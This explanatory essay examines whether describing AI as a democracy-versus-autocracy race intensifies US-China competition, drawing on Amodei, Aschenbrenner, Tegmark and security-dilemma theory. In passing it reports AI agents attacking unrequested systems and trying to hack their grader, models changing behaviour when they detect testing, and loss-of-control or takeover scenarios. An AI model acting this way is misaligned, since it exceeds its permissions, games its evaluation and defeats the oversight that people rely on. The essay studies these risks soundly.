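# Does Framing AI as Democracy versus Autocracy Intensify the AI Race?

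## The argument and the terms it uses

Since about 2017, many American politicians, technology companies and writers have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China. A common version makes it a contest between political systems, in which democracies must build the most powerful AI first because autocracies would use it to end or endanger freedom. Critics argue that describing AI this way makes China feel threatened, gives Americans a reason to hurry, and damages the chances of agreement between the two countries. They think it therefore helps bring about the disaster its supporters warn of. This claim about the effects of language could be false even if the two countries are in fact racing recklessly.

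Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, states the framing plainly: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The company expects that by 2028 there will be AI that transforms economies and armies. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could then automate surveillance and repression that have so far needed large numbers of human enforcers, and it urges the US and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, told the White House that American AI should prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI".

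The term *democracy-versus-autocracy framing* covers statements like these, in which the wrong winner would end or endanger freedom. *Race framing* is a wider term for any description of AI development as a contest with one winner, whether or not it involves political systems.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most tasks. Many people in this debate expect superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its own successor, which can help build the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of this process are arguably already visible in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on.

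A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Nobody knows whether AI could confer one. If coming first brings lasting dominance, second place is worth almost nothing and very large risks start to look acceptable. Otherwise, rivals will have many more chances to compete. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that superintelligence might locate and destroy an enemy's missile submarines, and also the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

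A safety margin is the gap between what a developer could build or release and what it does build or release, created by taking more time, testing more or holding back. A company that tests a finished model for two months before releasing it has a wider margin than one that releases its model the same week it is finished.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US placed broad export controls on China in October 2022. The controls are effective because developers need huge numbers of these chips to train and run AI models, and American and allied companies make the best ones.

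### Three things "AI race" can mean

Arguments for and against the framing tend to slide between three descriptions.

"AI race" can mean a race between developers, in which companies compete to reach some level of capability first. Such a race can happen within one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has criticised the race narrative for almost a decade, thinks this is the only race to AGI that exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he writes that the competitors are mostly American companies racing each other.

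The AI race can also be described as a contest between great powers for relative strength. The US and China could be in such a contest if both were democracies, or if both were autocracies. President Donald Trump talks this way. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his boast that America is "leading China, and all others", neither of which mentions freedom. It is also unclear what winning would involve. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates a military reading, in which AI resembles nuclear weapons and a state guards its best systems closely, from an economic reading, in which AI is more like oil. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that whether there is a race at all depends on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and on whether America and China are in a struggle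 for survival, as in the Second World War, or only competing for position, as in the Cold War.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the race as a contest between political systems. In this description, losing is worse because people would lose their liberty as well as their country's rank. The complaint against the rival also becomes its form of government. A great power can reassure another by limiting its forces or its aims, but a ruling party can do little to answer a complaint about its form of government short of giving up power. The entente strategy rests on this description. Under it, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, restrict rivals' access to it, and bargain from that position.

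A document can use one of these framings without the other. Anthropic writes throughout about political systems, but it objects to the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. The same paper later refers to a "race for compute", meaning chips. Trump's slogan includes a finish line but doesn't mention political systems.

The distinction matters because it determines what counts as evidence. An American company that shortens its tests for fear of another American company is not responding to talk about democracy. If Beijing resents export controls, it resents a policy, and might have resented it just as much had Washington announced it without any such talk. A critic of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing in particular has to show that talk about regimes adds something to a rivalry that would otherwise be about market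 share or power. Much of the critical literature addresses race framing as a whole, so its evidence applies only partly to this narrower claim.

### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's early version

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early statement of the critics' argument. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it in 2017, the year China's government published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The paper shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society.

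The paper's lasting contribution is to separate three dangers that the word "race" bundles together. First, talk of a race carries risks even if no one is racing. For example, a legislator who believes in the race may vote down a safety rule when no rival is close. Second, an actual race carries further risks, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Third, someone winning could also be dangerous. Slides from a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "What if race is won?" as a separate concern from safety, cooperation and conflict. Rendall and colleagues point out that the danger isn't limited to a Chinese win, because an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

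Each of these dangers calls for a different remedy. Changing the vocabulary might fix the harm caused by rhetoric, but it would do much less about a race already under way. It would not reduce the winner's power, which would be as great after a careful race with well-tested systems as after a reckless one.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies fought over a small pool of researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view has since hardened. The passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. Someone who holds the earlier view has to show that the rhetoric makes matters worse than they would be anyway, while someone who calls the story a fiction has to show both that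 China is not competing for dominance and that the story could start that competition. The story would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false or unsettled when people adopt it but causes behaviour that makes it true.

### The argument in four links

Critics put the argument in various ways. Laid out as a chain, it has four links:

1. The framing makes the rival feel threatened, so the rival speeds up.
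2. The framing justifies cutting safety margins at home.
3. The framing lowers the prospects of US–China cooperation.
4. Together, these effects raise the risk of war or of humans losing control of AI.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) gives the fullest account of the threat to the rival. American companies aim their warnings at the US government, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders come to believe the companies' claim that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subject to whoever leads, they will have good reason to do whatever it takes to catch up. If they can't, they will have good reason to stop the leader, for instance by disrupting the production of advanced chips, much of which takes place in Taiwan. Their response would confirm American fears. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes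 for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

Evidence for this link would include Chinese officials citing the American language, or Chinese spending, secrecy or plans for AGI changing after the language did. Chinese plans that predate the language would count against it, as would Chinese reactions that follow American policy and not the speeches. Werner's examples show how hard it is to separate the effects of language from those of policy. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. These steps don't show much about the effect of language, because Werner presents them as retaliation for American trade barriers and chip controls. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, and Anthropic notes that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls.

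The safety link is a claim about politics and management inside the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* calls the political half the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and AI firms invoke national security to argue that rules would handicap the country. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the general incentive to put speed ahead of caution in a race. The two camps partly agree here. Anthropic concedes that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that democracies need a lead large enough to allow caution. The camps disagree about whether the framing helps create that lead or only makes the race more hurried.

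The obvious evidence that the framing intensifies the race would be a safety rule that failed, or a test that a company dropped, because the people deciding were afraid of China. A lobbyist's mention of China is not enough. In the submission that warned of authoritarian AI, OpenAI also asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures, and a company might want that relief even if China had no AI industry. A pretext can still have an effect, though, if it persuades a legislator to oppose a rule they would otherwise have voted for. The framing is not the cause if the same rules would have failed anyway because of cost or ideology, or if companies set their release dates by watching their domestic competitors.

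Critics say the framing hurts cooperation by increasing mistrust between the governments and making things politically harder for moderates on each side. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, describes a meeting at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The White House had just released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand by an American attendee, but it is the right sort of evidence because it concerns the effect of the plan's language on a specific group. The article also mentions a press report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, so the hostile language had not ruled them out. The critics' argument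 would be weaker if the governments reached agreements while the rhetoric was most hostile, or if talks broke down over something else, such as chips, Taiwan or verification (checking that each side keeps its word).

In the last step of the argument, Rendall and colleagues describe two ways these effects could lead to catastrophe. The first is war. Racing could bring it about by speeding up the automation of weapons, making the balance of power hard to read, and frightening a state that sees its rival about to pull ahead. They have doubts about this route themselves, because both countries have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over data centres, at least until superintelligence looks imminent. The second is loss of control. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend remains an unsolved problem, and a race leaves less time to work on it,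 encourages secrecy, and makes joint research harder. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. Transformer reports that Wang, as head of the data company Scale AI, had also bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

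Nobody can confirm this link directly, since neither disaster has happened. The evidence has to come from formal models, earlier arms races and what engineers learn about controlling AI. If AI turns out to be easy to control, thinner safety margins will matter less.

Not every step in the argument depends on the one before it. The framing could weaken US safety rules even if Chinese leaders never heard it, so a critic who is wrong about Chinese perceptions could still argue that the framing raises the risk of losing control of AI. The argument about war depends much more on what Chinese leaders perceive.

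### Which way the causation runs

The opposing view is that the framing describes a rivalry it did not create, because two powerful states with opposed interests would compete for such a valuable technology however people described the competition. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing commonly add that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing.

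Both views predict that hostile words and racing will appear together. The words might cause racing, racing might lead people to talk that way, or something else, such as a jump in what AI can do, might cause both. Wording alone can't show which explanation is right, because people use the same phrases to describe and to persuade. *Mainframes*, a provisional study from CSET, a Georgetown University centre, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition and sorted them by purpose. Most of the descriptions were used to explain the state of the world. A growing share were used to urge a change in it or to criticise the frame, and the Americans who most often used the frame to urge change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The frame's share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, before China published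 its plan, though the count includes rivalry between companies.

A correlation between rhetoric and racing is therefore weak evidence for either side. Timing is better evidence, since a Chinese programme that began before the speeches cannot be a response to them. The most useful cases are those where leaders changed their language while the balance of power stayed roughly the same.

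## The case for a lead by democracies, and the direct replies

Most people who describe AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy argue that democracies should get ahead in AI and stay ahead. Some extra suspicion in Beijing might be acceptable if this plan would make the world safer, but otherwise the framing does harm and brings very little benefit. Two essays from 2024 describe the plan in the most detail, and one of their writers has since reversed part of his advice.

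### The entente strategy, step by step

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and economic growth. Amodei was less hopeful about politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace, since it helps whoever uses it and is especially handy for propaganda and surveillance. Anyone who wanted democracies to come out ahead would have to bring that about deliberately. His entente strategy runs roughly as follows:

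1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The aim is a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one.
2. The coalition uses this advantage to gain military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to other countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
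4. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same offer and giving up the competition than by facing a stronger opponent.
5. Democracies may then be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The plan doesn't call for a war, but it works only if the adversary watches itself fall behind for some years and then accepts terms. The coalition's AI must also do what the coalition wants, which Amodei largely took for granted because he had chosen to write about AI's benefits.

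### The healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had addressed that problem four months earlier in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He thought a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with much newer weapons routed Iraq's army in a ground campaign of 100 hours. He thought China could still win by building power plants and chip factories faster than America and by stealing the key algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because the machines used to watch and police the population would not rebel.

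In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it for safety, for example by doing extra work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) at the most dangerous moment. If a company found its newest model deceiving its testers while a rival was two months behind, it would have to choose between fixing the model and staying ahead. With a two-year lead, it could stop and fix the model. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from the same position of strength.

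This is a better argument than the claim that China must not win, because it takes the critics' worst fear as a premise. Someone who cares only about losing control of AI, and not about which country leads, could accept it.

### What Amodei says now

Amodei's next long essay on the subject, "The Adolescence of Technology", appeared in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He listed AI companies, including his own, as the next danger because they control the data centres and the most capable models and influence huge numbers of people every day. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like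 their autocratic adversaries.

Semafor, a news site, summarised the January essay's advice on speed as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei thought a general slowdown was untenable because autocracies would carry on. But he thought that if export controls held them back for a few years, democracies could use that time to build more carefully. In another essay that June, he still described cooperation mainly as something for like-minded democracies, protected by supply chains and export controls. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

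In September, Amodei (2026) changed his advice about speed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can.

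He did not think earlier calls for a pause had been right. He wrote that extra time would have been of little use in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter, and that studying those problems then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In the essay, Amodei also says democracies should slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the CCP, Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*. He agreed with the US Treasury secretary that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold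 War script* (Stan, 2026). That week he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", a remark Shultz (2026) seized on in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants both AI safety talks with China and firm export controls, and he welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for AI incidents. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

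In two years Amodei went from telling democracies to build quickly to telling them to slow down, while describing the contest with autocracy in much the same way. That counts against any claim that the framing always pushes people towards speed. In the September essay, the framing limits how far democracies may slow down. However dangerous the technology looks, they may slow only by the length of their lead, unless China slows too.

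### What if nobody can control the winner?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's first essay within days, in *The Hopium Wars*. He distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He called the race to AGI a suicide race because he believed companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. It wouldn't matter then whether a democracy won, because the winner wouldn't control the AGI.

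Tegmark's reply depends on how likely loss of control is, not on whether China is harmless or trustworthy. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They add that leading models can now often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence and concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. This evidence justifies serious alarm but doesn't establish that nobody could win the race.

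Amodei answers that the danger depends on how people build AI. He wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Some readers who commented under Tegmark's essay thought that he and Amodei were really disagreeing about probabilities. One guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely than an AI catastrophe, while people who worry about AI tend to rank the two the other way round. Another pointed out that the two estimates are linked, because a permanent dictatorship run by humans is possible only if humans keep control of AI:

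P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, given that humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

Suppose two people agree that, if humans keep control, the chance of permanent authoritarianism is 50 per cent. One thinks humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, which makes the overall chance of permanent authoritarianism 45 per cent and the chance of losing control 10 per cent. The other thinks the chance of keeping control is only 20 per cent, which makes those figures 10 per cent and 80 per cent. They would support opposite policies despite agreeing on the risk of authoritarianism if humans keep control.

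Whether to race depends on how much racing changes each risk, so the equation alone doesn't settle it. Someone who thinks AI will probably escape control whatever anyone does has little reason to care about the pace. Racing looks worst to someone who thinks control is achievable with several more years of work and unlikely without them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this is roughly the situation, since a race would undermine technical safety research and add to the danger of nuclear war.

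Tegmark told his critics that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. Such a person should want both countries to develop powerful AI tools that stay under control, and to keep deterring each other as they do now. His critics found this too easy. He had defined tool AI as AI that people can control, so he was only advising countries to build AI safely, which nobody opposes. One reader objected that a harmless assistant could still help its user build something harmful. Tegmark replied that safety standards would have to ban fully unrestricted assistants, and that companies should have to prove their products safe before selling them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Such a standard could work inside one country, but a supporter of a lead will ask who would enforce it in the other.

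Bauschard, who teaches debate and largely accepts that America has to keep up with China, says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI in general may escape human control but assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei considers both outcomes in the passage Bauschard quotes. He says that the Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI, and that even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks what a "lead" would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, more factories and wider use of AI, and nobody has shown how a small advantage on one measure becomes military domination.

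### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Whether a lead provides more time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose American companies are on course to build a dangerous kind of AI in 36 months and Chinese companies in 42, which gives America a six-month lead. If the American companies sprint and finish in 24 months, the lead grows to 18 months, but the Chinese companies still finish in 42. Sprinting only lets Americans spend more of those 42 months with the finished system.

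That could be worth something, because if Amodei's remark about bacteria is right, a month of research on a powerful model teaches more than a month on a weak one. But the total time available depends on the Chinese date. Export controls that pushed it back to 54 months would give everyone another year. Anything that brought it forward to 36 months, such as theft of American models or a Chinese decision to hurry, would take away six months. The best argument for a lead is therefore about holding China back and has little to do with American speed. Anthropic leans this way in its *2028* paper, where it describes the main task as deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". If the framing does alarm Chinese leaders into hurrying, it reduces the time its supporters are trying to preserve.

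Amodei hopes a year or two would be enough time for safety, which matches the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants democracies to lock in. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland says that making the risk very small would take *many* years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. If so, no plausible lead would provide enough time, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

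If the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's position. They disagree about how much time safety needs and what to try first, but neither thinks America should simply let China get ahead.

A government with a lead may not be willing to use it up on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about a safety regime. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The administration hasn't guarded the lead very consistently either, and has repeatedly loosened the controls on advanced chips.

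Some of the most vocal supporters of an American lead reject using any of that lead to slow down. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a newspaper column replying to calls for a slowdown, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says that America should be as careful as humanly possible but can't slow down. A country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, he argues, but one that falls behind in AI that improves itself may never catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, likewise agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

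Brose's reasoning exposes a problem with the argument for a lead. If a small gap could become permanent, a lead is valuable, but every month spent on safety looks like an enormous gamble, and officials will want to keep part of the lead in reserve. They also won't know how large that reserve is. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability as they can count planes or missiles, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that spies could erase a lead quickly. A government in that position would probably use less of its lead for safety than it could.

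The lead also doesn't belong to any single company. America may be a year ahead of China while its top companies are only weeks apart, so a company that stops for six months loses its place to an American competitor. Amodei concedes this. In his second step, he asks companies in democracies to coordinate, and he says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government help.

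Some facts support the defenders. Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended steps like his outside evaluators to the whole industry, and Anthropic has put off a training run by six weeks. The defenders can also say, correctly, that a country with no lead has no such choice to make, which is a good reason not to give a lead away. But this doesn't show that Americans would use a lead as Aschenbrenner expected, and the record so far is only modest evidence that they would.

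### Would the rival wait?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that would justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They say a country has reason to race if it believes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational and know this. But a rational rival that knows this also has reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system that could overpower a nuclear-armed state would probably also be able to overpower its makers if they failed to control it. If they did control it, a few people in the winning country would hold more power than the country's constitution was designed to restrain.

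The argument is that the race isn't worth its risks if these beliefs are false, and that winning it could mean war, loss of control or dictatorship at home if they are true. This is elegant but not quite conclusive, because a government can believe in superintelligence enough to spend tens of billions of dollars on it without believing in it enough to attack another nuclear power's data centres and risk losing cities in a nuclear war. Across a wide range of beliefs, a rival would race, steal and sabotage but not attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, which would make a preventive war less likely.

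That comfort may not last. The same three writers recall that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. The entente strategy, if it worked, would give democracies such an advantage. Werner fears that Beijing might then try to stop the leading side, and Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that raises the same concern. Bauschard writes that a big American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

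Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Supporters of a race often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma applies depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. For example, if winning is worth one unit more to a country than shared restraint, and a catastrophe is ten units worse, then racing against a rival that holds back is worth it only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in eleven. Above that, even a selfish country prefers restraint.

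These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out Amodei's greatest worry, that one side will hold back while the other cheats. The worse life would be under the cheater's dominance, the more trust a country needs before it can hold back. People who think that an autocracy's victory would end freedom, and that autocracies can't keep their word, will therefore need far more assurance than people who see an ordinary rival. They may be right on both counts, but good verification would reduce the need for trust either way.

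The critics therefore mostly favor cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could achieve most of the hoped-for benefits of a race at much lower risk. Rendall and colleagues doubt that treaties would work, since better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware that nobody can monitor. They have more faith in joint safety research, which might succeed where arms control fails and would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it.

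Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. If he is right, the fourth step of the entente strategy, in which isolated adversaries give up competing, is the least likely to succeed. Amodei's newer proposal has a milder form of this weakness, since he asks China to cooperate on pace while American policy aims to keep it behind. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, made this complaint within days of the September essay.

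The supporters' best answer is that a weaker party often signs an agreement when the alternative is worse, and that China's leaders, like America's, don't want AI to escape their control. Salib also accepts the use of pressure. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. On that view, American advantages are most useful for bargaining, and some of them would have to be open to negotiation.

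## International relations theory: do hostile words cause rivalry or describe it?

Pressure helps in a negotiation only if the other side thinks a bargain is possible. Chinese leaders have something to negotiate about if they believe that America wants AI companies to slow down or wants to stay the stronger power, but almost nothing if they believe that America wants their party out of power. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how governments form such beliefs and how much the beliefs matter compared with the actual balance of power.

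### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. The best-known account of how it works is by Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In outline:

1. No authority above states can enforce their agreements, so each state has to provide for its own safety.
2. A state that is content with what it has builds up its forces as a precaution.
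3. Its neighbour can't be sure that the forces are for defence. Even if it trusts the state's present leaders, they can't bind their successors.
4. The neighbour builds up its own forces.
5. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes the neighbour knows this too. It decides that only an aggressor would have reacted that way, and builds more.

Jervis found an example of the fifth step in the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By that reasoning, a Soviet complaint about NATO was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning an attack. Anyone who thinks only a would-be tyrant could object to a democratic lead in AI is reasoning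 the same way.

Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), picks out two variables in Jervis's account that affect how severe the dilemma is: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The British navy was hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because Britain needed warships to protect its trade but could use the same ships to cut off anyone else's. AI may be even harder to classify, because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state could hardly prove that its AI was peaceful without opening its military and economic secrets to inspectors.

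None of the five steps requires hostile words, so two governments that never criticized each other could still frighten each other into an arms race. Critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing therefore can't rely on the security dilemma alone, and have to show that the framing makes it worse.

### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis contrasted two kinds of conflict that call for opposite policies. In a spiral, both states would settle for what they have, but each arms because it fears the other. Threats make a spiral worse, and reassurance can slow it down. In the other kind, one state wants to expand and will take whatever its rivals let it take. This kind calls for deterrence, because reassurance invites more demands.

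Mistaking a spiral for a situation that calls for deterrence, or the reverse, can be disastrous. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well suited to a Germany that wanted only to keep what it had, and that it "helped destroy Europe". Much of the argument about framing is over which of these situations America and China are in. Werner describes a spiral between them, while the entente strategy is mostly a plan for deterrence.

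The same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, so it is hard to tell from behaviour which kind of conflict is under way. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) reviewed the American and Soviet evidence then available and found both kinds in one rivalry. Stalin looked for openings in Iran, Turkey and Korea and held back mainly where he expected strong resistance, which is the sort of behaviour deterrence is meant to address. After the mid-1960s, however, neither government was building up nuclear weapons in the hope of political gain. Both were afraid of falling behind, and Jervis thinks the build-up itself became a source of conflict.

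Fear also has less predictable effects than the critics' first link assumes. A Soviet ambassador later recalled that by the early 1950s Stalin thought America was preparing an unprovoked, all-out war. According to Jervis, this fear restrained Stalin more than it made him belligerent. But Jervis finds it hard to imagine any reasonable reassurance that would have persuaded the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons. A frightened China might likewise act more cautiously around Taiwan but take more risks in developing AI. For anyone worried mainly about losing control of AI, the added risk would outweigh the added caution.

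### What ideology adds

Jervis argues that extreme differences of ideology make conflicts worse, partly because they give states more to fear from being cheated. A state that holds back while its rival arms could, in the worst case, lose its independence. That prospect is less frightening if the two countries have similar values or political systems, so they can take more chances on each other.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing while the rival holds back is worth 3, a race between the two is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

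4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is at least 50 per cent. Now suppose the country's leaders become convinced that losing to this particular rival would end their way of life, and they mark the worst outcome down from 1 to −5. They now have to be about 88 per cent sure of the rival before they hold back. Formal models of AI races include a related quantity, called enmity.

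Supporters of the framing can accept this calculation. If life under the CCP's dominance would be that bad, 88 per cent is the right standard, and people who say so are describing the stakes correctly. Critics have to argue either that supporters overstate the stakes or that describing them this way changes what the rival does.

Hostile talk about a country's regime might cause rivalry because a ruling party can't bargain away its own form of government. The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Jervis quotes, thought that Western officials came to hate the Soviet leaders for what they did, but that the Communists hated Western governments "for what they were, regardless of what they did". A government hated for what it is gains nothing by behaving better. Concessions may even endanger it, because they weaken it against an opponent who has no reason to stop making demands. If Chinese leaders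 believe that Washington really objects to one-party rule, and America proposes limits on AI, they will wonder what it will ask for next.

The political scientist Mark Haas has collected evidence that leaders do think this way. His 2005 book *Beyond Power Politics* uses cases from the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War to argue that the ideological distance leaders perceived between each other shaped how threatened they felt. Part of the threat is domestic, since a foreign example can encourage opponents at home. According to Jervis, revolutions abroad could set off unrest in Austria after the Napoleonic Wars, but not in England. The Austrian statesman Metternich therefore claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states, which British leaders rejected.

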